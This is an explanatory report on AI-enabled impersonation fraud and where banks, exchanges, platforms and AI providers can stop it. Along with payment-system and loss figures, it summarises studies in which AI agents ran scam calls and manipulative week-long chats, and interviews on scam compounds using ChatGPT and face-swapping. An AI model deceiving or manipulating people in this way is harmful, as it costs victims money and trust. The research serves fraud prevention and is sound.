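# Stopping AI-enabled impersonation fraud at the payment: evidence on banks, crypto exchanges, platforms and AI providers

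## How does an impersonation fraud end in a payment that cannot be undone?

In impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as a person or organisation the victim trusts, such as a bank, tax office, relative or employer, to get money. Often the victim believes the story and sends the money from their own banking app, without the criminal ever breaking into the account. UK banks and regulators call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

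The trade body UK Finance counted almost half a million authorised push payment (APP) scams in 2025 over Faster Payments, the UK's main instant bank-transfer system, with losses of £460.9 million. Those figures, which cover fake investments and other scams as well as impersonation, appear in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. In the United States, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 32,424 complaints from the public about criminals posing as government officials, up from 17,367 a year earlier, with losses of $798 million. Fake technical support cost complainants a further $2.1 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses by email as a supplier, lawyer or colleague to divert a payment, cost $3.0 billion.

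Criminals reach the victims of impersonation fraud through phone networks and online platforms, and they increasingly use models supplied by AI providers to write messages, hold conversations and imitate voices. Banks, payment companies and crypto exchanges become involved last, when the victim pays. The victim has usually lost no money until the payment leaves, and recovering the money afterwards is hard. This is the basic case for acting at the payment, and its strength depends on what happens at each step.

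### One fraud, from the first call to the cash

In an invented example, Helen, a customer of a UK bank, receives a text message about a card payment she does not recognise. Ten minutes later a man rings and says he works in the bank's fraud team. He has faked his number so that her screen shows the bank's. Her phone network carried both the text and the call, and could have filtered the first and blocked the second. If the criminal used a commercial AI service to write the text or generate the voice, the AI provider could have refused the request, although a request for a polite message about an unusual payment looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or a criminal. Helen's bank has played no part so far and has no way of knowing about the text or the call.

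The caller then spends half an hour persuading Helen. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that pose as victims to draw out criminals' account details, and it models scam conversations as following a regular order. The scammer builds trust, introduces the story, asks for money, and gives the destination account only at the end, because a defender who learns the account number can get the account closed. Someone who overheard the first twenty minutes of Helen's call would therefore know that a fraud was under way but not where the money was to go. Hardly anyone does overhear, because the phone network doesn't listen to the calls it carries and the operator of an encrypted messaging app cannot read its users' messages. Helen or someone in the room with her could stop the fraud, which is why the man tells her to stay on the line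 and speak to nobody.

He says her account is no longer safe and she must move £8,000 to a new one. She types in the sort code and account number he reads out. This is the first thing her bank can check. As the sending firm, meaning the firm the victim pays from, it can compare the payment with her history and see that it is a large sum, goes to someone she has never paid and would nearly empty her account. Satyam and colleagues point out that the usual warning signs of a hijacked account, such as an unfamiliar device or a strange login time, are missing when the real customer makes the payment. The bank can check the payee's name, show a warning, telephone her, hold the money or refuse to send it. These measures are called friction, which means anything that slows, questions or blocks a payment before it leaves. Staff at UK firms told Frontier Economics that in high-risk cases specialist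 teams often had to speak to customers directly to get them to think again, which they called "breaking the spell".

Helen confirms, and the £8,000 goes to an account at a second firm, the receiving firm. The account belongs to a student who answered an advertisement for easy work from home. It is a mule account, one that receives and passes on stolen money. Some holders know what they are doing, but Satyam and colleagues describe others as unwitting, recruited through job offers or romance scams. The receiving firm knows how old the account is, what normally comes into it and whether money starts to leave within minutes of arriving. It can freeze the money if it acts before the money has left the account.

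The money usually moves on quickly. Whoever controls the student's login splits the £8,000 into smaller sums and sends them to accounts at three other firms. Frontier Economics uses "second-generation mule" for an account that receives funds from another mule account and never deals with the victim. Each firm has to judge a single transfer without seeing the rest of the chain. Frontier asked 23 UK firms what they had done about APP fraud since April 2023, and the firms reported measures against onward transfers less often than measures against outgoing or incoming fraud. Firms also said that real-time data sharing was still difficult. It has little value until most firms take part, it may cost small firms more than they get back, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

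Finally, somebody withdraws the money as cash, uses it to buy crypto or sends it abroad. The cash machine's operator, the crypto exchange or the foreign bank is then the last firm with a record of the money, and perhaps the last with a chance to hold it.

From the payment onwards, every firm in this chain holds the money for a time and has a customer it was supposed to identify. The firms involved earlier hold no money and seldom know for certain that a call or message is false, but they can act at a larger scale. A phone network that blocks one faked number may protect hundreds of people at once, while a bank has to decide payment by payment. Some frauds never reach an electronic payment. In 2025 the FBI recorded about 725 complaints about gold courier scams, in which criminals posing as officials or technical support send someone to the victim's door to collect cash or precious metals.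 Losses came to $311.8 million, roughly $430,000 a complaint. If the victim has to withdraw the money or buy the gold first, a bank may still have a chance to ask why.

### Push payments and pull payments

Helen's transfer was a push payment, in which the payer tells their own bank to send money. Most UK push payments run over Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). A card purchase is a pull payment, because the merchant uses the customer's card details to collect the money.

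The difference matters because a bank can be liable when a pull payment is reversed. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how this works for cards. The merchant sends the card details and the price to its own bank (the acquiring bank), which asks the customer's bank (the issuing bank) for approval through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside, and the transfer follows, typically in a daily batch. Most card networks let the customer dispute the charge for many months afterwards. A reversed charge is called a chargeback, and the acquiring bank has to pay it if the merchant has vanished.

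Acquiring banks protect themselves against this liability by assessing merchants before opening an account, and some refuse risky types of business such as online pharmacies. Banks that accept these merchants charge them 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and commonly hold back a tenth of their revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover later disputes. Chargebacks work because a solvent party has agreed in advance to be liable and has kept money aside to cover them.

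No one on the receiving side of Helen's transfer has made such an agreement. The receiving firm opened an ordinary current account for a student, charged little for it and held back no money. Pay.UK, the company that runs Faster Payments, says in *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025) that card scheme rules cover the card, the request and the transfer, but no single set of scheme rules governs a payment between bank accounts from end to end.

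Finality is useful, and much of the payments industry wants more of it. Pay.UK wrote that paper because shops that accept bank transfers wanted to be sure the money would arrive before they released the goods. If customers could recall transfers at will, the risk would pass to honest payees, and buyers could cheat sellers by collecting the goods and then recalling the payment. Card payments already carry that risk, and merchants pay for it in fees. Cards don't fully protect against impersonation either. When a caller talks a victim into buying gift cards, the victim buys them from a real shop, which supplies exactly what the customer paid for.

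### Getting the money back

A payment rail is a system that carries money between accounts or wallets. On each rail that impersonators favour, the sender can do little to undo a completed payment, and recovery depends on another firm freezing the money before it moves again.

There is very little time to stop a Faster Payments transfer. Pay.UK examined 21 months of single immediate payments, about 7.7 billion of them, and found that the receiving firm accepted or rejected every one within the system's guideline of 10 to 15 seconds at most. Receiving firms rejected 0.2%. They gave another 5% a "qualified" acceptance, meaning that the money would reach the payee's account later, for instance because it was a savings account or the firm's systems were down. Even those payments were irrevocable, although the money might not reach the payee for hours.

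After that, the sending firm can only ask the receiving firm to return the money. Under the *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026), it must tell the receiving firm about a reported scam within two business hours, counted between 9am and 5pm on working days. If Helen reports the scam at 6pm on a Friday, her bank has until 11am on Monday. Some banks surely move faster, but the deadline is long for a system that settles payments in seconds. If the receiving firm recovers any money, it must send it back within three business days of finishing its investigation. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, but the refund comes from the two firms' own money and does not reverse the original payment. Any money recovered afterwards goes first to those firms, up to what each paid out, and the victim gets any remainder.

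Frontier Economics found that in the first year of the refund rules, UK sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and got back some or all of the money in 28% of claims. The recoveries must therefore have been partial, concentrated among smaller claims, or both. Larger sending firms tended to recover more than smaller ones. No figures exist from before the rules, so it is unclear whether recovery is improving.

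Instant euro transfers leave even less time. EU law sets a limit of ten seconds, and the ECB's *Status update on SCT Inst scheme* explains that firms need timestamps in milliseconds to tell whether a payment has exceeded it. Within that time, the receiving firm must make the funds available or reject the transfer, as Payment Expert (2026) reports, and SEPA Instant, the scheme behind these payments, no longer sets its own maximum amount. Banks across the euro area have had to receive instant transfers since January 2025 and send them since October 2025, according to the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation*. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer Inter-PSP IGs 2025* (2025), a technical guide to interbank messages, includes a "request for recall by the originator" and a separate message for returning funds. As the word "request" implies, the sender gets the money back only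 if the other side returns it.

Money stolen through American wire transfers, the usual route for large business payments, can sometimes be frozen if victims and the FBI act quickly. The FBI tells victims to ask their bank at once for a recall, and its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* adds that they should request a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if its own customer later objects to losing the money. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team runs the "kill chain", a process for freezing stolen money. The team contacts the receiving bank directly and, if it knows the money has moved on, the next bank as well. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and got $679 million, or 58%, frozen. The share was 61% for transfers within the United States and about 52% for money sent abroad, a figure calculated by subtracting the domestic cases from the total.

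The 58% and 16% figures measure different things. The FBI counts money that has been frozen but not necessarily returned. It also chooses its cases. The 3,900 it took on were about one in every 260 complaints it received that year, and they averaged almost $300,000, whereas the average UK scam is nearer £1,000. Few investigators will spend a day pursuing a loss that small. The American figure does suggest that stolen money often stays in the first account long enough for a determined caller to get it frozen. In August 2025 a couple buying a house wired $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and the real lawyers tried without success to reach the receiving bank. The full sum was still there when the FBI team made contact.

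In a second case, one freeze helped protect the next victim. In March 2025 an older buyer in Missouri wired $1.3 million for a property to a fraudulent account. The team had it frozen and learned that the account's owner was also a scam victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, already on alert, asked the sending bank to check the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

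A group of large banks owns Zelle, a US network for instant payments between individuals. A customer can generally cancel a Zelle payment only if the recipient has not yet enrolled, and a fraudster will have enrolled. The available figure covers refunds by banks, not money recovered from fraudsters. Satyam and colleagues cite a 2024 US Senate investigation which found that the three largest owner banks reimbursed scam victims 12% of the time in 2023.

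When a victim pays in crypto, there is no receiving bank to ask for the money back. Nobody can reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it, so recovery depends on the money reaching a company that can freeze it, such as an exchange or the issuer of a dollar-linked token. Complaints involving crypto accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses that the public reported to the FBI in 2025.

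### Where the choke-point idea comes from

A choke point is a step that many frauds must pass through, that few firms control and that fraudsters cannot easily replace. The idea that payment is a choke point is older than the current wave of fraud and comes largely from research on email spam.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the weakest point in the business behind spam. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, traced the sites that sold pills, fake watches and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders. They then asked how many alternatives there were to each resource the sellers relied on, and what it cost to switch.

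Most of the chain was cheap to replace. A domain name could cost under a dollar, and some sellers of hosting that resisted takedown charged as little as $30 a month. One Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the domains, but its large share mattered little because its customers could move elsewhere at once. Banks were harder to replace, since a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. Transaction records for 76 of the orders led to 13 acquiring banks, and three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam that advertised them. The team kept buying for another four months, and although many sellers changed banks, only one bank appeared that the team had not already identified.

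Nobody had tried this proposed approach on any scale. A year later, McCoy and colleagues were able to test it because brand owners had begun making test purchases, identifying the merchant account behind each one and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the acquiring bank. The researchers followed 40 sales operations over two years and recorded what happened to the next order after a merchant account stopped working.

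| What happened to the next order | 185 accounts with no complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Went through at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

In the last row, orders failed only slightly more often after a complaint, a weaker result than the study's reputation might suggest. Complaints did push sellers out of their banks, and a seller forced out was likely to forfeit the revenue the bank had held back, which in many cases could exceed $1 million. Among software pirates, 6 of 16 accounts with complaints led to no further sale, against 8 of 44 without. Among pharmacies, complaints made no such difference. McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against pirated software to the campaign's persistence in pursuing every seller, and then each new account a seller opened, until no bank wanted the business.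 In late 2011 one operator told its partners that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another, and a forum user wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in pirated software.

The pharmacies responded by trying to screen out test buyers. They telephoned customers to confirm orders, asked for scans of driving licences and refused certain cards. These checks lost them sales, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

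These findings may not fully apply to Helen's £8,000. The spam sellers needed merchant accounts that had passed a bank's checks, stayed open for months and held large sums of the sellers' own money as security. A mule account is an ordinary personal account that needs to stay open for only an afternoon. If the receiving firm freezes it, the criminal loses one victim's payment and the student loses his bank account. In McCoy's data, complaints usually got a merchant account closed within 30 days, which is too slow to stop money passing through a mule account. Visa could also fine a bank in Azerbaijan, but no comparable body sets terms for every bank, payment company and crypto exchange through which stolen money might pass.

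Replacing mule accounts costs criminals something. Satyam and colleagues model the accounts as a finite pool that criminals must pay to refill, and in their simulations scamming becomes unprofitable once enough of the apparent victims are AI agents collecting account numbers. The limited pool and the price of refilling it are assumptions of the model, and the researchers did not measure how quickly gangs recruit mules.

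The concentration of firms does carry over, unlike that of accounts. The 23 firms that gave data to Frontier Economics handle 95% of UK Faster Payments by volume and by value. However many mule accounts there are, nearly every UK bank-transfer fraud has to pass at least twice through a group of a few dozen regulated companies. The last part of the definition, whether fraudsters can go elsewhere, is doubtful. If the big banks tighten their checks, criminals can recruit mules at firms with weaker ones, or send victims to a payment system that the rules do not cover. This displacement can make a control look more successful than it was.

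### A simple model of losses

A short formula helps to compare controls that act at different steps:

**loss = contacts × share persuaded × average payment × share of payments not stopped**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang contacts one million people and persuades 1,000 of them (0.1%). If each tries to send £2,000, the attempted fraud totals £2 million. If banks stop 40% of that, the loss is £1.2 million.

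Now suppose AI doubles the number of contacts and raises the share persuaded by half, to 0.15%. Three thousand people then try to send a total of £6 million. If banks still stop 40% of that money, £3.6 million gets through. To hold the loss at £1.2 million, they would have to stop 80%, cutting the share that gets through from 60% to 20%.

| Attempted fraud | Loss if banks stop 40% | Share banks must stop to hold losses at £1.2m |
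|---|---|---|
| £2m | £1.2m | 40% |
| £3m | £1.8m | 60% |
| £4m | £2.4m | 70% |
| £6m | £3.6m | 80% |
| £12m | £7.2m | 90% |

Because the formula is a product, halving the number of contacts does as much good as halving the share of payments that get through. If phone networks blocked half of the gang's two million calls, attempted fraud would fall to £3 million and banks would need to stop only 60% of it. The case for acting at the payment therefore depends on how far each factor will move and at what cost. Recovery is a further factor. Getting back 16% of the original £1.2 million would reduce the loss to about £1 million, the same gain as raising the share stopped from 40% to roughly 50%. A refund on its own changes only who bears the loss, unless the prospect of paying refunds makes firms stop more fraud.

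In practice the factors also affect one another. A more convincing caller persuades more people and probably leaves them readier to click through a warning, so better deception may both raise the share persuaded and lower the share stopped. Criminals who run into a transfer limit may ask for several smaller transfers.

The formula also leaves out honest customers, such as people paying a builder or a landlord. Faster Payments carries roughly 370 million immediate payments a month, based on Pay.UK's figures, and Frontier Economics counted around 35,000 scam payments a month after October 2024, so about one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. If a bank held one payment in every thousand and caught every fraud, it would still hold about nine honest payments for each fraudulent one.

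## What has AI changed about impersonation fraud?

Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, sound, images or video on request, mainly affects the first two factors in the loss formula, the number of people a gang contacts and the share it persuades. It makes each contact cheaper, so a gang can attempt more. Cloned voices, altered video and fluent writing in any language make the impersonation more convincing. Software can also now hold the conversation, which used to require a person on the phone or at a keyboard.

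Helen's caller needed only a script and a faked number, not AI. The National Assessment Centre (2026), which assesses organised crime for the UK government, judges that criminals currently use generative AI to enhance existing frauds and have not created entirely new ones with it. The main question is therefore how much more money the enhanced frauds take. There is much less evidence on that than on criminals' use of AI.

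### Cheaper contacts and better disguises

Some of the best information on how gangs use AI comes from people who worked for them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. The compounds run romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake crypto investment. The stranger usually poses as an invented person, so these scams are related to impersonation fraud rather than a form of it, but the labour is similar.

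All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to write replies to victims' messages, rewrite drafts in a chosen style, and translate them into languages including Arabic, Cantonese and Portuguese. Gangs also routinely used face-swapping software on short video calls to reassure victims who wanted to see the other person. A minority of the insiders described newer experiments, in which some gangs generated many versions of the opening "wrong number" message, which probably helps against filters that look for identical texts, and some had one worker run several AI-assisted chats at once.

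Fraudulent contacts do seem to be increasing. The National Assessment Centre thinks it highly likely that language models, used with ready-made phishing kits, are causing significant growth in fake messages. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) includes BioCatch data from nine UK financial institutions, where scam attempts rose 62% and phishing attempts 140% in 2025. BioCatch sells defences against these attacks, and its figures do not separate AI-written messages from the rest.

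AI has also given criminals a way to reach victims without contacting them, because a chatbot the victim trusts can direct them to a fake website. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, fraudsters set up copies of its closed website. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that a scam-checking service found in June that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions. When a software agent pays on a user's behalf, a fraudster might deceive the agent and never deal with the customer.

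### The Arup video call

In early 2024 a finance worker at Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about £20 million ($25 million) to criminals after a video meeting with people who looked like colleagues, including the chief financial officer. These apparent colleagues were deepfakes, synthetic video and audio imitating real people.

The standard defence against a suspicious email from the boss is to speak to the boss. The deepfake defeated that defence because the meeting seemed to be that conversation. But it did not give the criminals access to the company's bank accounts. An employee with authority to pay gave the instruction, a bank carried it out, and the money went by transfer into an account the criminals controlled, as in simple email fraud. Ordinary controls could have stopped it: a call to a number already on file, a second person to approve the payment, or a question from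 the bank about the payee. The bank's question is the least dependable of these for a large company because, as UK Finance points out, businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

Arup's loss was also very unusual. UK Finance keeps a separate count of "CEO scams", in which a criminal poses as a senior manager to get an urgent payment. The highest annual total since 2020 is £13.4 million, which is less than Arup lost, so the series cannot include that case. CEO scam losses fell from £11.9 million in 2024 to £5.6 million in 2025, across 197 cases. In the United States, the FBI received 135 complaints in 2025 about business email compromise that mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million. Adding one fraud the size of Arup's would nearly double that total.

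### Conversations run by software

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) showed in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* that software could carry out a scam call from start to finish. They connected GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, to a voice interface and a web browser, and had it attempt five scams, five times each, on real websites. It succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36%). The success rate was 60% for stealing a Gmail login, 40% each for an Instagram login and a crypto transfer, and 20% each for a bank transfer and for posing as a tax official to demand a gift card. Successful scams cost under $0.75 each on average. Many failures came from mishearing a username or password.

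Those rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the model is long out of date and the test didn't measure persuasion. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the 36% measures only how well the software operated the websites. In the bank-transfer test, the software extracted the victim's login details and moved the money itself, which is account takeover rather than authorised push payment fraud. A caller like Helen's has to persuade the victim to make the payment in their own banking app, but doesn't have to operate a browser, the step that gave the software most trouble.

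Another early project, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024), tested people's reactions to phone calls from voice bots. The volunteers did not know the callers were software. They held invented personal details, and each new group received stronger warnings about giving such details to strangers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a later study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, describes the rate at which the bots obtained sensitive information as "substantial". Real victims may well be more careful, though, because the volunteers lost nothing by giving away invented details.

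Gressel and colleagues ran a longer and more natural test, in which volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners they believed were both people. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made small typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. The other was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human 18%. Volunteers also rated the agent higher for emotional trust and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

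Only 22 people completed the study, so the difference in compliance is about ten people against four. The partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles. The human partners did this as part of their ordinary work, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, would probably do better. Even so, the result is good evidence that software can win a stranger's trust by text, and the models tested are already more than a year old. No experiment of this kind has asked volunteers to part with their own money, so it remains untested whether people who install a free app on request would also send their savings.

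The interviews found no case of software running a whole scam in the compounds. Gangs have a clear incentive to automate, because in one division of about 300 people, 87% of staff did the scripted work of finding victims and gaining their trust. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. That obstacle shrinks whenever model prices fall or police raid a compound. In every insider account, senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. Gangs did not trust software or ordinary workers with that stage, where a mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

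### What the complaint figures can show

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, or 71%. The three types closest to what banks call impersonation fraud accounted for only $57 million.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
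|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |

The count of frauds that used AI is almost certainly too low. A victim who received a well-written email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, and a good voice clone works because the listener takes it for the real person. Complaints with a likely link to AI included just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Some victims of such calls surely still believe they heard a human impersonator.

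The label can also overstate AI's role. The FBI applies it whenever the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint about a fake trading platform that advertised AI software would seem to qualify, even if the scammers used no AI. Where criminals did use AI, the victim might have paid without it. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million labelled as AI-related and more than $8 billion in total investment losses shows that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. But the gap would also exist if most of those scams used no AI.

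Average losses are a rough test of whether AI makes fraud more lucrative, and the results are mixed. Complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $40,000, roughly twice the overall figure, but mostly because so much of the money was in investment fraud, where losses are usually large. In government impersonation the averages were close, at about $27,000 with AI and $25,000 overall. In fake technical support the AI-labelled cases had smaller losses, averaging $34,000 against $45,000 overall. In business email compromise they had larger losses, averaging $224,000 against $123,000, but there were only 135 of these AI-labelled complaints, so a few large losses could have shifted the average.

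British figures show a steep rise in reports of AI-enabled fraud, from a very low base. RUSI quotes a 370% increase in reports naming AI as an enabler from the 2025–26 assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The City of London Police, who run the service, announced a 395% rise, from 193 reports to 956, and do not explain the difference. They put losses at £9.6 million, up from £1.2 million, which is about 0.3% of the £3.2 billion that victims reported losing to all fraud that year.

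Part of the rise may come from a change in how the police collect reports. Report Fraud, which formally replaced an older service in January 2026, asks victims for more detail. Police warned that this makes comparisons with the previous year harder, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*. Their warning concerned hacked accounts, but a more detailed form could also draw out more mentions of AI. So could publicity, since people who have heard of voice cloning are more likely to suspect it.

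### UK impersonation losses fell as AI spread

Banks' own loss figures don't rely on victims to say what technology the criminal used. UK Finance publishes separate yearly totals for impersonation scams in which the criminal poses as the police or the victim's bank, and for those in which the criminal poses as another organisation, such as a utility or government department.

| Year | Police or bank staff | Other organisations | Both | Cases |
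|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £90.9m | £55.8m | £146.7m | 40,905 |
| 2021 | £137.3m | £77.5m | £214.8m | 55,633 |
| 2022 | £109.8m | £67.8m | £177.6m | 45,367 |
| 2023 | £78.9m | £57.3m | £136.2m | 34,156 |
| 2024 | £67.9m | £37.2m | £105.1m | 27,559 |
| 2025 | £55.5m | £36.9m | £92.4m | 24,451 |

Losses peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and fell every year after that, to 57% below the peak by 2025. The figures in this table count against the prediction that cheap voice cloning would produce a wave of successful fake bank calls in Britain.

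The figures don't rule out that AI has made impersonation fraud worse than it would otherwise have been. UK Finance counts only cases in which the victim lost money, so a large increase in attempts would not show if banks and customers stopped enough of them. It credits public campaigns and the warnings customers see while making a payment with helping to prevent fraud. The remaining frauds may be more persuasive, since the average loss to a fake police officer or bank employee roughly doubled, from about £4,700 a case in 2021 to £9,200 in 2025, and victims went from making about two payments each to more than three. But the average loss could also rise because warnings and checks stop the simpler attempts first, even if the criminals' methods haven't improved.

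Banks also record some AI-assisted impersonation as investment scams rather than impersonation fraud. According to the City of London Police, investment fraud accounts for the largest share of AI-linked reports, and victims commonly describe generated videos of trusted public figures endorsing a scheme. Investment scam losses rose 40% in 2025 to a record £221.5 million. The £9.6 million in reported AI losses is far too small to explain that £63 million increase, unless most victims failed to notice the AI. UK Finance blames fraudulent adverts and social media posts. It also says victims can take years to discover such a scam, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 probably began earlier.

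In America, by contrast, reported losses to government impersonation among people aged 60 and over rose from $208 million in 2024 to $413 million in 2025. Criminals targeting either country can buy the same models, so the tools alone can't explain why losses fell in Britain and roughly doubled in America. The British figures come from banks and the American ones from victims' complaints, and a change in reporting could exaggerate the American rise. But British victims have had a better chance of a refund since October 2024, which gives them more reason to report fraud, and the British figures still fell. Differences in payment systems, phone networks, public warnings and choice of target are all possible explanations. Of these, banks and their regulators control only the payment systems.

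### Fake customers and mule accounts

Victims whose complaints mentioned AI tended to pay by methods that are hard to reverse. Crypto was involved in $659 million of their $893 million in losses, or 74%, compared with 54% of all losses reported to the FBI. This is mostly because investment fraud, in which victims typically pay into fake crypto platforms, makes up a large share of the losses. The fraudster's use of AI does not by itself change what a bank or exchange sees when it decides whether to approve the payment.

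AI may change who holds the account that receives the stolen money. The National Assessment Centre reports that gangs use generated material to create fake identities for bank account applications. In UK Finance's report, BioCatch and its partner Nasdaq Verafin describe deepfakes used during account opening, and "selfie injections", which feed a fabricated image into an identity check in place of the live camera feed. If this becomes easy, a gang can replace a frozen mule account without recruiting another person. That would weaken the case for stopping fraud at the payment. BioCatch saw reports of mule activity rise 16% in 2025, but the figure does not separate invented account holders from real ones.

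Criminals may be using the same tools to get into existing accounts. Some victims told the police they believed a cloned voice had got past their bank's telephone security. Even so, UK telephone-banking fraud fell 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall to voice-recognition software and declining use of telephone banking.

A fraudster using an invented identity still needs an account at a regulated firm and still has to move the stolen money through it. Better forgeries should therefore weaken the checks a firm makes when it opens an account more than its later checks on how the account is used.

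## Does making banks refund victims reduce fraud?

A receiving firm has more reason to look for mule accounts if it loses money whenever it misses one. Most UK firms lost nothing in that position until the reimbursement requirement took effect on 7 October 2024. It makes payment firms refund eligible victims of APP fraud and splits the cost between the sending and receiving firms. The regulator wanted it to compensate victims and to give firms a financial reason to prevent fraud; compensation alone would not stop criminals from getting the money.

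### Who pays, and for which payments

When Helen reports the fraud, her bank must normally refund her within five business days. It can pause that deadline to gather information, but it must decide by the 35th business day. It then recovers half of the refund from the firm where the student held his account, so her £8,000 costs each firm roughly £4,000. The split stays the same even if only one of them ignored obvious warning signs. The three firms that received the money next owe nothing, because only the firms that sent and received the victim's own payment are liable. This may help explain why firms told Frontier Economics about fewer measures against onward transfers than against fraud entering or leaving their accounts.

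Refunds are capped at £85,000 a claim, though more than 99% of eligible claims are smaller than that, and the sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100. The firm can also refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, which means far more than ordinary carelessness. The customer must have ignored a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam, failed to report it promptly (and within 13 months of the last payment), not answered reasonable questions about the claim, or refused to involve the police. A firm can't apply this exception, or the excess, to someone whose vulnerability made it materially harder to resist the scam.

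The rule covers individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and small charities, but not a company the size of Arup. It excludes international payments, payments to crypto exchanges and transfers between two accounts at the same firm. It also excludes transfers between the victim's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the receiving account. If Helen's caller had told her to open an account at a crypto exchange and move the £8,000 there, her bank would have had no duty to refund her.

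Before October 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code introduced in 2019, which covered around 90% of relevant payments by 2022. In 2023, signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Other firms refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Under the code, the firm sending the payment bore the cost, and the receiving firm generally paid nothing. These refund rates roughly indicate how the new rule changed each firm's finances.

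| Firm's role in the payment | Typical cost to it of each £1 stolen, 2023 | Cost to it of each £1 refunded under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm that had signed the code | 68p | 50p |
| Sending firm that had not signed | 17p | 50p |
| Receiving firm | nothing | 50p |

The rule reduced what an outgoing scam cost the large banks that had signed the code, and Frontier Economics accepts that this could have weakened their incentive to stop such scams. It increased the pressure on receiving firms and on sending firms that had not signed the code. If refunds reduce fraud by costing firms money, those firms should show the greatest improvement.

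### What happened to losses

Frontier Economics used monthly records that the regulator required 23 firms to provide, and estimated losses across the market using figures from 19 firms. It compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025. It treated the months between as a transition because firms began to prepare once the regulator published its final policy in December 2023.

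The comparison dates each loss by when the victim paid, because a claim that reached a bank in November 2024 might concern a payment made before the rule began. It includes only scams that victims reported within six months of paying. Without that limit, fraud in the latest months would look lower than it was, because many victims had not yet reported it when firms submitted the data in December 2025. In 2023, scams reported within six months made up 80% of the value of all reported scams.

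Losses peak every summer, and the 2023 period includes a whole summer but no January, February or March, so a plain comparison of averages would exaggerate the fall. Frontier therefore fitted an equation to the monthly totals:

**monthly losses = 2023 level + change during the transition + change after the rule + extra for each of June, July, August and September**

The estimated fall after the rule was £6.1 million a month, or about 21%, from about £29 million to £23 million. That is £73 million a year. Leaving out the summer terms gives a larger fall of £7.7 million a month. Starting the transition three months later gives £5.5 million, and starting it earlier gives £7.0 million. The difference between the two periods is far too big to be month-to-month noise, but the equation cannot show what caused it.

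The fall was steeper as a share of the money sent through Faster Payments. Scam losses dropped 36%, from £181 per £1 million sent in 2023 to £116 in the year after the rule. The two percentages differ because the value of payments grew by roughly a fifth. The larger figure is the better measure if fraud naturally grows in line with payments.

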